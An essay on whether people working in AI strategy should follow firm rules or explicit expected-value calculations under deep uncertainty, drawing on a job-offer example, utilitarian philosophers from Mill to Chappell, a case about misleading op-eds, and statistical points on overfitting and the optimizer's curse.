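# Simple Rules and Explicit Calculation under Deep Uncertainty in AI Strategy

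## Rules, calculation and deep uncertainty

People can make a hard decision by following a rule they chose beforehand, or by estimating the likely effects of each option when the decision comes up. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and engineers have long argued about when each method works better. The argument matters to people who try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, because many of their decisions have high stakes, come up only a few times in a career, and have effects that nobody can clearly trace afterwards. "AI strategy" covers their choices, and their organizations' choices, about how to influence the course of AI: which jobs to take, which research to pursue, what to say in public, which policies to support, and what a company should commit to.

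### A job offer

Suppose an AI safety researcher has a standing rule against work whose main effect is to make frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, more capable. A leading AI company offers her a job making the training of its largest models more efficient. The hiring manager also promises her real influence over safety, including a say in whether new models are fit for release.

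Her rule is fairly common. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contains a similar rule of thumb against work where "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The guide calls this rule "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody knows how to build such systems safely.

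If she decides by rule, she asks whether the main effect of this job is to make frontier models more capable. For training efficiency it plainly is, so she declines. She doesn't need to forecast AI progress or judge whether the manager is sincere. She does have to classify the job, and other jobs would be harder to classify. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a standard technique for getting models to do what people want, but 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably sped up the whole field as well.

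If she decides by calculation, she lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability *p* and a value *v*, and adds up the products:

EV(option) = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + … + pₙ × vₙ

This sum is the option's expected value, and she chooses the option with the highest expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her work on training does 10 units of harm by making dangerous systems arrive sooner, and that her influence on safety would prevent 100 units of harm if the company keeps its promise and none if it does not. The job she would otherwise do counts as zero.

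| | Company honors such promises (probability p) | Company does not (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | +90 | −10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of taking the job is 90p − 10(1 − p), or 100p − 10, which is zero when p = 10%. If she thinks the chance that the company keeps its word is 5%, the expected value is −5 and she should decline. If she thinks the chance is 20%, the expected value is +10 and she should accept.

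She has some evidence about p. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team. Several senior members of that team left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because they never got access to it, and the company then dissolved the team. That is a reason to lower p, but it is one promise by one company to a whole team, so it doesn't settle whether her own figure should be 5% or 20%. A cynic might reasonably say 1%, and a friend of the manager 30%.

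She could try averaging over that range. If she treats every value between 1% and 30% as equally likely, the average is 15.5%, the expected value is +5.5, and she takes the job. If she instead treats each doubling as equally likely, so that the range from 1% to 2% gets the same weight as the range from 10% to 20%, the average drops to about 8.5%, the expected value is roughly −1.5, and she declines. Nothing she knows about the company favors either weighting.

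The harm figure is just as uncertain. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a role that advances its capabilities, and published the 11 replies it received in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the effort. Another replied that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that individual top researchers account for large amounts of the total progress. The break-even value of p is the harm divided by the benefit, so if the harm in the example is 1 unit instead of 10, she should accept whenever p is above 1%, and if it is 30 units, she should decline whenever p is below 30%.

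### Risk and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists use *risk* for situations where the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. (In "AI risk" the word just means danger.) In the 1920s, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk in this sense from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Roulette is a standard example of risk. A bet on one number on a 37-slot wheel pays 35 to 1, so its expected value is 35/37 − 36/37, a loss of about 2.7 cents on the dollar. This figure can be checked against the results of a few thousand spins.

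*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how actions lead to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. Published definitions differ in scope. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* mentions only the model and the probabilities. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) adds disagreement over which outcomes matter, how much they matter, and where the problem's boundaries lie.

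The job offer meets every condition for deep uncertainty. The problem with the probability is already clear. The model is also in dispute, because speeding up AI might not do harm. Slower progress now might let unused computing power accumulate, so that later progress comes faster and leaves less time to adapt. One respondent in *Anonymous advice* listed six considerations of comparable size, three for capabilities work, two against it and one whose direction is unclear. If that respondent is right, the −10 in the table could be a positive number. Values differ too, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how to weigh a slightly lower chance of catastrophe against years of delay in new medicines.

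80,000 Hours picked its respondents partly because it knew they disagreed, so the spread of answers does not measure opinion in the field. It does show that well-informed people can differ on whether the answer is positive or negative. In one reply, the answer could be either, depending on how much a person contributed to good faith between the major AI companies, which this respondent cared about most. The respondent measured that contribution by how far it lowered one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. A contribution of 0.1% might be too small to justify capabilities work, and 10% would be more than enough. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring their own effect on trust between companies to within a factor of a hundred. The respondent seems to have seen the problem, and in effect kept the calculation for people who can make the estimate, while giving those who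 doubt their judgment a simple rule, to stay out of capabilities research altogether.

Better estimates of p would not fix another problem, which is that the table itself may be incomplete. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that a formal decision model can start only after someone has drawn up the table. That person must have thought of every act worth considering and every contingency that matters, and divided the possibilities finely enough to see what follows from each act. The researcher's table has two rows. A third might be "ask for a place on the safety team instead", which one of the anonymous experts recommends trying. Its columns leave out the possibility that she changes. Another expert warned of people who join a company to learn, make friends there, and end up believing that the danger is overblown without ever hearing an argument they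 would have accepted at the start. If that happened to her, she might keep her say in the company's decisions but stop using it for its original purpose, and the +90 would be wrong even though the company had kept its promise.

Some analysts have responded to deep uncertainty by giving up the search for a single best forecast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, describes one such approach, robust decision-making, a family of computer methods for finding strategies that work across many futures.

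### Picking an answer and excluding an action

The word "rule" covers two rather different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A *heuristic* is a simple procedure that reaches an answer by ignoring part of the available information. For example, someone who is asked which of two cities is larger, and has heard of only one, can name that one without considering anything else. A researcher with a list of populations can check how often this procedure gives the correct answer.

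A *firm rule* excludes certain actions and is not reopened whenever a calculation seems to favor an exception. One example is "Do not deceive." Such a rule doesn't determine which of the permitted actions to take, so a person who will not deceive still has to decide what to say, or whether to speak. There is also no list of correct answers to check the rule against. Its worth depends on the harmful exceptions it prevents and the beneficial ones it gives up, and usually nobody observes either kind. So an experiment in which a heuristic beats a complex model at guessing city sizes does not by itself support a rule against deceiving people, or against taking certain jobs.

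Rules that exclude actions also vary in firmness. 80,000 Hours says its rule of thumb "isn't always decisive", and allows exceptions where the reduction in risk probably outweighs the increase. Hard cases therefore still require calculation, and the rule only places the burden of proof on those who want an exception. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much stricter. Its "very strong default" is to expect that helping with frontier capabilities research is among the gravest mistakes a person can make. Even this is only a default, whereas the researcher's rule in the example is fully firm, since it has no exception for promises of influence.

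How broad a rule should be is a separate question from how firm it should be. One expert in *Anonymous advice* thought the simple view that capabilities work is bad was right on average but "barely useful as heuristic", and offered six questions to ask about each project instead. The expert still recommended a narrower rule, that people should avoid work on the likely bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), even when it would help their careers, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or comes with careful safeguards. The main example of bottleneck work was making the training of large models more efficient. The narrower rule would probably exclude the researcher's offer too, unless she counts a promise of influence as a clear benefit.

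The same choice between rule and calculation comes up in the other parts of AI strategy. A research group can refuse to publish anything that advances capabilities, or can judge each paper on its merits. An organization can publicly report every danger it sees, or save its warnings for when people are most likely to listen. A policy position can also be a rule. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on building AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

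An AI company has to decide whether to fix in advance the point at which it will stop. In an interview quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, said that he personally could not name a test result that should trigger a halt. In unclear cases, he would want to know whether a pause would move governments and competitors to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. But he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. So even someone who prefers to judge case by case may rule some things out in advance.

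### Which procedure, given that outcomes matter

Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an action right, from a *decision procedure*, the method a person or organization uses to decide. Choosing between rules and calculation is a choice of procedure, so someone who cares only about consequences can still follow a rule. For example, someone saving for retirement may care only about the final sum and still put the same amount into an index fund every month without forecasting anything, because her forecasts would probably cost her money. Two-level consequentialism, which R. M. Hare and Peter Railton defended in different forms, applies the same idea to ethics.

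The researcher may hold her rule because she believes that helping to build dangerous systems is wrong whatever follows from her refusal. In that case, evidence about the accuracy of forecasts gives her no reason to change her mind. Or she may believe that only outcomes count, and that people in her position get better outcomes by not reopening the question. Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. In a footnote about the move, he asks separately whether working at a harmful institution could have good consequences, whether it would be permissible even if it did, and whether it fits a broader policy that one would have chosen knowing less. The researcher's rule does not exclude his kind of job, but he made the decision largely by weighing effects, and he reports being "less sure than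 I'd like to be" that Anthropic is good for the world on balance.

Evidence can bear on the second basis, which concerns whether one procedure produces better outcomes than another across all the occasions when people would use it, given the mistakes they would actually make.

Suppose a hundred researchers receive offers like this one. Twenty of the jobs would do good, worth +10 each, and eighty would do harm, at −10 each. The researchers estimate the expected value of their offers and accept the jobs their estimates favor, which are 16 of the 20 good ones and 24 of the 80 bad ones. They have judged 72 of the 100 cases correctly, but the total result is 160 − 240 = −80. If they had all followed the rule and declined, the total would have been zero. If they had mistaken only 8 of the bad jobs for good ones, calculation would have done better than the rule, with a total of +80.

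Defenders of calculation can correctly reply that researchers who knew these error rates could include them in the calculation. They would see that 24 of the 40 offers they found attractive were bad, and would turn down all 40. An ideal calculation never does worse than the rule, because it leads to following the rule whenever the rule is better. The dispute is then about how people calculate in practice, given what they actually know about their own errors.

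Nobody has counts of outcomes for decisions in AI strategy. A researcher who declines a role never finds out what influence she would have had, and one who accepts sees only one course of events, in which her contribution is very hard to separate from those of thousands of other people.

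## Philosophical arguments for firm rules

Without counts of outcomes, the case for firm rules has to rest on general facts about the people who calculate. They are short of time and information, and they tend to find reasons for what they already want. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that does the most good for everyone it affects, have argued from these facts since the nineteenth century. Most value rules only for their results, but they disagree about what to do when a rule forbids an action that someone has confidently calculated to be better.

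### What utilitarians allow

Critics of utilitarianism objected that people don't have time to work out how an action will affect general happiness before acting. Mill answered in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn what murder, theft and lying lead to. He compared them to sailors, who go to sea with a Nautical Almanac calculated in advance. People likewise go through life with "secondary principles", such as the rule against lying, already worked out.

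Mill thought people needed to go back to the first principle, happiness, only when two secondary principles conflict. He allowed some lies, chiefly when only a denial could keep a fact from a criminal or a dangerously ill person and so save someone from great and undeserved harm. But he wanted people to recognize such exceptions openly and define their limits, so that they would not spread. He probably would not have accepted a private calculation as grounds for some other lie.

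Mill's defense of a rule is only as strong as the experience behind that rule. People have seen the results of lying for thousands of years, but the rule against helping to make frontier AI models more capable is a few years old, and nobody has seen its results yet. People working on AI strategy can therefore use Mill's argument to defend honesty and promise-keeping, but not most of the field's own rules.

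Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), noticed that utilitarians and ordinary moralists disagree about exceptions to moral rules but seldom about the rules themselves. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Henry Sidgwick's Esoteric Morality* (2018), he considers exceptions for anyone in unusual circumstances and for people with unusual "qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". He thought a community of enlightened utilitarians would accept both kinds, but that announcing them in the actual community might weaken ordinary morality more than it improved it. He concluded that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend in public, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

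Of these writers, Sidgwick leaves the most room for breaking a rule on the basis of a confident calculation, provided that the breach is kept quiet and sets no example. But people judge for themselves whether they are exceptional enough to do this. In a field full of clever people who believe they understand a danger that the public has missed, many will decide that they are.

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) described two imaginary characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can survey every consequence at once and needs no rules. The prole cannot think critically at all and has to get his principles from others. Everyone is a mix of the two, and in Hare's two-level scheme, people use critical thinking, as the archangel does, to choose a set of fairly simple principles, then follow them intuitively.

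Hare gave several reasons for this division. Principles have to be simple enough to learn and general enough to cover new situations, people often have no time for critical thinking, and under stress they "cook" their calculations. People easily persuade themselves that a lie to get out of trouble does a lot of good and little harm, when an impartial observer would see that the indirect harm is much larger. He also warned against judging a principle by its strangest cases. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, a driver who thinks only about being trapped in a burning car will wrongly decide not to wear one.

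Hare's principles still allow exceptions. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He therefore refused to call moral principles "rules of thumb", which a gunner can depart from without feeling anything. He said philosophy cannot tell a person when to override a principle, because that depends on how far the person can trust himself. According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, he later held that critical thinking is needed when principles conflict, or when something highly unusual about a case raises doubt about whether they fit it. Almost every decision in AI strategy has something highly unusual about it, so anyone who wants to reopen a rule there can easily claim that Hare's view permits it.

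Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, wrote about a person's lasting motives more than about rules. He introduced the sophisticated consequentialist, whom *The Alienation Objection* describes as someone committed to living a life that in fact has good consequences, but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Railton's example is Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low, although the fare would do more good as a gift to charity. The trip may be the wrong act, yet Juan may do more good over his life as a devoted husband than if he calculated the value of every visit. Railton lets Juan skip the calculation for a particular trip, as long as he would change his whole way of life if he came to think it was indefensible.

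Cocking and Oakley (1995) replied that this does not rescue friendship, because the problem lies in the person's standing readiness to end the friendship if it stopped serving the general good, and not only in their everyday thinking. Someone with that readiness is an odd kind of friend. The same worry applies to a colleague who keeps secrets only as long as she believes that doing so does good.

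Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked what follows if the best motives to have sometimes lead to wrong acts. In his example, Clare gives her child a small benefit out of love when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Parfit says that she acts wrongly but without blame, because she acts on a motive that it would be wrong for her to lose. On this view, Clare can correctly calculate that helping the stranger would do more good and still have good reason to remain someone who won't act on that calculation.

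Another of Parfit's examples supports firm rules for a separate reason, which would apply even to someone who calculated perfectly. A driver stranded in the desert promises to pay a passing stranger a reward once he is home, in return for a ride. The driver cannot lie convincingly. If he always does what is best for himself at the moment, he will have no reason to pay after he gets home. The stranger can see this and leaves him in the desert. A man who keeps his promises gets the ride. Parfit used the case to discuss self-interest, but it also applies to someone who calculates on behalf of the world. An ideal calculation can do worse than a rule only when other people react to how a person decides. An AI company's rivals and regulators do react, so a company known to calculate can lose benefits that a firm rule would have secured.

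Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) goes furthest, making rules the criterion of rightness. An act is wrong if it breaks the code whose acceptance by nearly everyone in each new generation would have the greatest expected value. That value takes into account the burden of teaching the code and gives some priority to the worst off. A person may not break one of the code's rules even when confident in a calculation that doing so would do somewhat more good. However, the code includes a rule to prevent disaster, which can outweigh the others.

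Hooker's disaster-prevention clause could cover nearly everything done by people who think AI might kill everyone. But under Hooker's own test, the clause must do good when nearly everybody accepts it, including people who predict disasters that never happen. A clause that let anyone who sincerely predicted a catastrophe deceive the public would do badly on that test.

### Rule worship and collapse

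In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) argued that a rule has no weight beyond its results in the case at hand. Suppose that following a rule gives the best results 99% of the time, but someone has calculated the consequences of breaking it in one case, is fully confident that the calculation is impartial, and knows that breaking it would be better. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow the rule anyway and allow avoidable misery.

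Smart reworked Mill's almanac analogy. The tables in a real almanac agree with the astronomy behind them. Smart asks the reader to imagine a sky with rare irregularities, so that the tables are right 99% of the time while a long direct calculation is always right. A navigator with no time for the calculation should use the tables. But it would be absurd for a navigator to do the calculation, find that it disagrees with the tables, and steer by the tables anyway.

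But Smart conceded that if the chance of a slip in the long calculation is high enough, the navigator may be right to trust the tables, even though they contain errors. He thought that moral calculations go wrong in the same way. A man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he will do better by following common-sense morality. The charge of rule worship therefore applies only when the person *knows* that breaking the rule would have better results. Mill and Hare defend rules because people so often don't know this, so they can accept nearly all of Smart's argument.

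Smart did not think this modesty should extend to public affairs. He wrote that the hydrogen bomb was a greater danger than the divorce rate, and that his kind of utilitarianism made good sense in international relations. His example was France, which had walked out of the United Nations to avoid a discussion of Morocco and said it was within its rights. Smart wanted to ask instead whether the discussion would serve humanity, but he admitted there were good grounds for thinking it would do more harm than good. The example rather weakens his advice, because he reached a better question through calculation but not an answer he was prepared to defend. There is also no obvious reason to think officials or AI executives are less biased about their own institutions than husbands are about their marriages.

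Hooker needs a different reply to Smart because he keeps the rule in some cases where breaking it would be better. He says his theory doesn't begin from a duty to do as much good as possible. He accepts it because its rules match the moral convictions people hold on reflection and explain what those convictions have in common. He is therefore not being inconsistent when he declines to maximize the good. But if someone cares about AI only because of its consequences, this reply gives them no reason to follow his rules.

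According to the collapse objection, rule utilitarianism turns into the case-by-case kind when worked out properly. In the version that Hare credits to David Lyons, the rules keep gaining exceptions. "Keep promises" does worse than "keep promises except to save a life", which does worse than a rule with two exceptions, and so on, until the perfect rule requires exactly what a perfect calculation would. Smart argues that if "do whatever has the best results" is itself one of the rules, then every harmful application of another rule is a conflict between rules, and rule utilitarians of his day agreed that such conflicts should be settled case by case.

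The usual reply depends on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* draws between a rule's observance utility, which is the good that comes of actually doing what it requires, and its acceptance utility, which is roughly the good that comes of people trying to follow it. A rule that allows adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might have higher observance utility than a stricter rule. But it could easily have lower acceptance utility, because would-be adulterers who are good at rationalizing would convince themselves that many marriages are breaking up. Hooker counts acceptance too, which is why his code stays short enough to teach, and he can answer Smart's version by leaving "do whatever has the best results" out of the code. The rules would collapse for archangels, but they don't for people, because people who try to follow a rule don't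 always do what it requires.

Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie pointed out a problem with this reply. A person who knows that her rule is only a device for producing good results also knows, when she is tempted to break it, that it has no authority of its own. Hare replied in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, that a military commander can think about tactics, final victory and the principles of his training all at once. According to the encyclopedia, the comparison works for rules of thumb but is doubtful for principles that are supposed to evoke guilt, and that seems right. An organization, unlike a single person, can avoid this problem by having one group choose the rules and another follow them.

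### How reliable the judgment has to be

Smart's concession turns the dispute into a question about error rates, which arithmetic can help answer. Suppose someone seriously wonders on 1,000 occasions whether breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 of these occasions is a true exception, giving 20 exceptions and 980 ordinary cases, and that the person judges both kinds of case correctly 90% of the time.

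She recognizes 18 of the 20 true exceptions. She also mistakes 98 of the 980 ordinary cases for exceptions. So 116 cases look like exceptions to her, and only 18 of them are:

P(real, given that it looks real) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

Ordinary cases outnumber true exceptions 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false exceptions than there are real ones. The figure is therefore well below 90%, which is how often she is right and roughly what most people would expect.

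Suppose also that a correct exception gains 10 units compared with keeping the rule, and a mistaken one loses 100, perhaps because it destroys trust that took years to build. If q is the chance that the exception is real, breaking the rule is worthwhile on average only when 10q is greater than 100(1 − q), which means q must be above 100/110, or about 91%. Here q is only 16%. If she acts on all 116 apparent exceptions, she gains 180 units and loses 9,800. If she always keeps the rule, she gives up only the 200 units that the 20 true exceptions were worth.

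For breaking the rule to be worthwhile, she would have to judge correctly about 99.8% of the time. Agreement from others could justify breaking it instead. Suppose two advisers, each also right 90% of the time, examine the case separately and agree with her that it is an exception. The first adviser's agreement raises the chance that she is right from 16% to 62%, and the second's raises it to 94%. These figures hold only if the advisers' errors are independent of hers and of each other's. Two friends who read the same things, fear the same outcomes and heard about the case from her will mostly repeat her mistakes.

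All of this fits into one condition. Let e be the share of apparent conflicts that are true exceptions, t the chance of recognizing a true one, f the chance of mistaking an ordinary case for one, G the gain from a correct exception and L the loss from a mistaken one. Breaking the rule on a positive judgment pays when

e / (1 − e) × t / f > L / G

In the example the left side is 1/49 × 9, or about 0.18, and the right side is 10.

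The same condition shows where the argument for rules gives out. The table keeps her judgment at 90% and changes the other numbers.

| True exceptions | Gain if right, loss if wrong | Chance that an apparent exception is real | Chance needed | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10, 100 | 16% | 91% | Keep the rule |
| 1 in 2 | 10, 100 | 90% | 91% | Keep it, barely |
| 1 in 50 | 10, 10 | 16% | 50% | Keep the rule |
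| 1 in 5 | 10, 10 | 69% | 50% | Use judgment |
| 1 in 50 | 100, 10 | 16% | 9% | Use judgment |

When a mistaken exception does no more harm than a correct one does good, using judgment works better than following the rule once more than 1 apparent conflict in 10 is real. This is plausible for a crude rule in a fast-changing field, such as a rule against any contact with AI companies. In the last row, true exceptions are as rare as in the first, but missing one does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, so it is worth acting on a judgment that is probably wrong.

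That last row matters in AI because people who expect a catastrophe can make G as large as they like. A commenter on Chappell's post, discussed below, wrote that many careful utilitarians would endorse stealing money to fund AI safety research, given the enormous value of preventing extinction. But the condition depends on the *ratio* of loss to gain. If stolen money could reduce the risk of extinction, a theft that discredits AI safety research could raise it. Higher stakes therefore increase both the loss and the gain, and don't by themselves favor the exception.

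The weakest part of the argument is the source of its numbers. Hare's 95% and 5% for seat belts were only illustrative, but he could point out that real statistics exist. Nobody has counted the apparent conflicts in AI strategy, or how many turned out to be real. And the person who must estimate her own error rate to decide whether to trust her judgment may also be skewing that judgment. If she badly wants the exception, she will probably decide that she is right 99.9% of the time. This is the best reason to prefer a firm rule, one that is not reopened in each case, to a habit of correcting each calculation for bias, because she could also get the correction wrong in her own favor.

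### Naive and prudent utilitarianism

*Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (Chappell 2022) builds a general account on this kind of reasoning. Chappell posted it during the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a well-known utilitarian. A naive utilitarian does whatever a quick estimate of the most obvious consequences favors. A prudent one has the same goal but takes into account that such estimates are known to be unreliable. Chappell compares them to two archers trying to hit a target on a windy day. The naive archer aims straight at the target and misses, while the skilled one aims to the side to allow for the wind and hits it.

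Chappell borrows six reasons from Mackie for distrusting case-by-case calculation. People usually lack the time, and when they have it, they lack the information. Their interests and affections distort their judgment, and weakness of will can stop them from doing what they judged right. Others may use even a correct exception as a precedent for a wrong one. A working morality that demands too much will fail to guide anybody. He concludes that violating people's rights is "practically guaranteed to have negative expected value", and that the idea generally shouldn't even occur to a prudent utilitarian, just as a good driver doesn't consider swerving into oncoming traffic.

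He insists that this is not rule utilitarianism, because the goal is still to do the most good in each case. The rule is followed because it is better evidence of what does the most good than the rough estimate is, so following it is not rule worship. In the invented example, the act that was estimated to gain 10 has an expected value of 0.16 × 10 − 0.84 × 100, a loss of about 82. He also distinguishes the prudent utilitarian from Railton's figure, who may have motives that aren't utilitarian, and from someone who stops believing in utilitarianism because believing it does harm.

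Chappell's argument is convincing for murder, theft and fraud, where the losses are large, true exceptions are rare and the temptation is familiar. But "practically guaranteed" is an empirical claim, which Chappell supports with general reasons rather than counts of cases. The claim is weaker for milder acts, and most hard choices in AI strategy involve milder acts than theft, such as choosing which true things to emphasize.

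A critic on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argues that people now use the phrase "naive consequentialism" to end an argument without answering it. The critic attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, the view that people will always find justifications for breaking moral rules, good or bad, so a person who finds one should treat it as a product of faulty reasoning. The critic objects that biases don't all point the same way. Someone who wants power should distrust an argument for seizing it. But many people in this community take great pride in their honesty, and other people judge rule-breakers more harshly than rule-keepers. Such people have strong motives to *reject* an argument for breaking a rule, even when the argument is correct.

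### The misleading op-eds

A test case illustrates the objection. A campaigner thinks AI is quite likely to cause human extinction, but her writing and public appeals about it have drawn no response from the public or policymakers. Somebody then gives her a persuasive argument that the best way to slow AI down is to publish striking articles about its environmental damage, including its water and electricity use, carbon emissions and rare earth mining. She doesn't find these concerns convincing and is uncomfortable with arguing from them. Publishing the articles would bring her no personal benefit, and she would no longer see herself as someone who seeks the truth.

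The objection is right about bias. Hare's liar is trying to get out of trouble, and Smart's husband wants his divorce. The campaigner wants the opposite of what the argument recommends, so her accepting it is better evidence than usual that the exception is real. The reliability calculation can take this into account. Suppose that her reluctance makes her miss half of all true exceptions but leads her to mistake only 1% of ordinary cases for exceptions. Out of 1,000 apparent conflicts, with 20 true exceptions, she would recognize 10 and be wrong about roughly 10 others. An exception that convinces her is then real about half the time, roughly three times the earlier figure of 16%, and merely calling her naive would ignore that difference.

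Half is still well short of 91%, so the case depends on the losses and on how common true exceptions are. Mackie's other reasons, which don't concern her motives, count against the op-eds. The most damaging is the lack of information, because good motives don't help her estimate how likely each step of the plan is to succeed. Readers have to be persuaded, their anger has to restrict data centers, the restrictions have to slow the most dangerous development and not just move it elsewhere, and the delay has to make people safer.

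A campaigner who warns of something that nobody has yet seen has little to offer except her credibility. If readers learn that she published arguments she didn't believe because they were useful, they have reason to suspect that she doesn't believe her warnings about extinction either, and they may come to suspect everyone who gives similar warnings. One op-ed, on the other hand, can achieve only a small part of any slowdown the campaign might bring. A loss ten times the gain seems a fair guess, and at that ratio even someone as reluctant as she is should break the rule only if more than about 1 in 6 apparent conflicts is real.

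She might answer that nobody will find out, since nobody can prove what a columnist privately thinks. This is Sidgwick's secret exception, and like his, it is unlikely to stay secret. The argument that persuaded her would persuade others with the same fears, so many people would be keeping the secret in a field where people change jobs and fall out. Mill thought that a person considering such an act should be aware that it belongs to a class which "if practised generally, would be generally injurious".

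She can still write about the environment, since data centers do use a great deal of electricity. Her rule could forbid only asserting what she believes is false, or it could also forbid giving readers a false picture of how much something matters. The narrower version would let her present true but trivial facts as a crisis, and if readers noticed, she would lose their trust just as surely as if she had lied. The broader version is therefore probably better. Under it, she can write accurately about water and power, say how large the effects are, and state in the same article that her main worry about AI is a different one.

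## Statistical reasons why calculation can mislead

The arguments for firm rules so far rest mostly on human weaknesses such as haste and wishful thinking. But even a person with unlimited patience and no self-interest would have to work from limited evidence, and her honest estimates could still mislead her. She may build a model so detailed that it fits the accidents of the few cases she has seen. She may also compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimate, which she has probably overrated.

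### Fitting the accidents of a sample

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate overfitting with London's mean daily temperatures for 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomial curves to each sample. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, one of degree 2 has a single bend, and each further degree allows another bend. Higher-degree curves fitted the sampled days more closely, but the error on days outside the sample fell only until degree 4 and then rose. A very flexible curve bends to fit an unusually warm day in March, even though that day's temperature is no guide to other days in March.

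Nobody knows the true curve for London, so Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose underlying temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, and drew samples of 30 observations with random noise added. When the truth is known, the average error of a prediction can be split into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a thousand people each receive a different sample of 30 observations and fit a curve of the same degree to it. Bias is the gap between the true curve and the average of their curves. Variance measures how widely their curves scatter around that average. Noise is the part of a day's temperature that no curve could predict.

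Curves of degree 1 and 2 are biased because they can't match the true pattern, however much data is available. Curves of degree 3 or more have no bias, but their variance grows with each extra degree. In the invented place, the degree 2 curve, though biased, predicted better than the degree 10 curve.

When someone fits k coefficients to n observations by least squares, the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the observed points, is k/n times the variance of the noise. A polynomial has one more coefficient than its degree, so this average variance rises with the degree.

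| Curve | Coefficients | Variance with 30 observations | Variance with 300 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Degree 3 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Degree 10 | 11 | 0.37 | 0.037 |

With 30 observations, degree 2 predicts better than degree 10 if its squared bias is below 0.27 on this scale; with 300, the threshold falls to 0.027. So the same simplification can improve predictions when data are scarce and worsen them when data are plentiful. With few enough observations, a wrong model can even predict better than a model of exactly the right form. That didn't happen in the invented place, where degree 3 predicted best and both the simplest and the most complicated curves did worse.

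The researcher with the job offer has far fewer than 30 observations. She based her estimate of the chance that the company would keep its word on one promise that OpenAI broke. A colleague who happened to know of a promise that was kept would start from a different figure. She could make her model more realistic by adding the manager's sincerity, the reaction of rival companies and the effect of unused computing power. Each addition may reduce bias, but she would have to guess another number, and her guess would depend on which stories she had heard.

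Her rule has no variance, since everyone who follows it declines the job whatever they have heard, but that doesn't make it accurate. Whether it beats her calculation depends on how far "decline" is from the right answer in cases like hers, and she can't learn that from the formula.

Simple procedures don't always have low variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best, a heuristic that chooses between options using the first piece of evidence that favors one of them, had no bias but still did worse than a more elaborate version. Almost all of the difference came from variance. They conclude that any method for learning from sparse data has to rely on assumptions about what patterns the world contains, and that these assumptions can be wrong.

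### Choosing the option that looks best

The other problem arises even if every estimate is correct on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its actual value to be lower than the estimate.

Suppose two options are both worth zero, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 unit too high or 1 unit too low. If we choose the option with the higher estimate, that estimate will be +1 75% of the time and −1 the other 25%, when both estimates are too low. The chosen option's estimate therefore averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even though each option's estimate is right on average.

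The effect grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's results for options that are all worth zero, when the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Options compared | Apparent value of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

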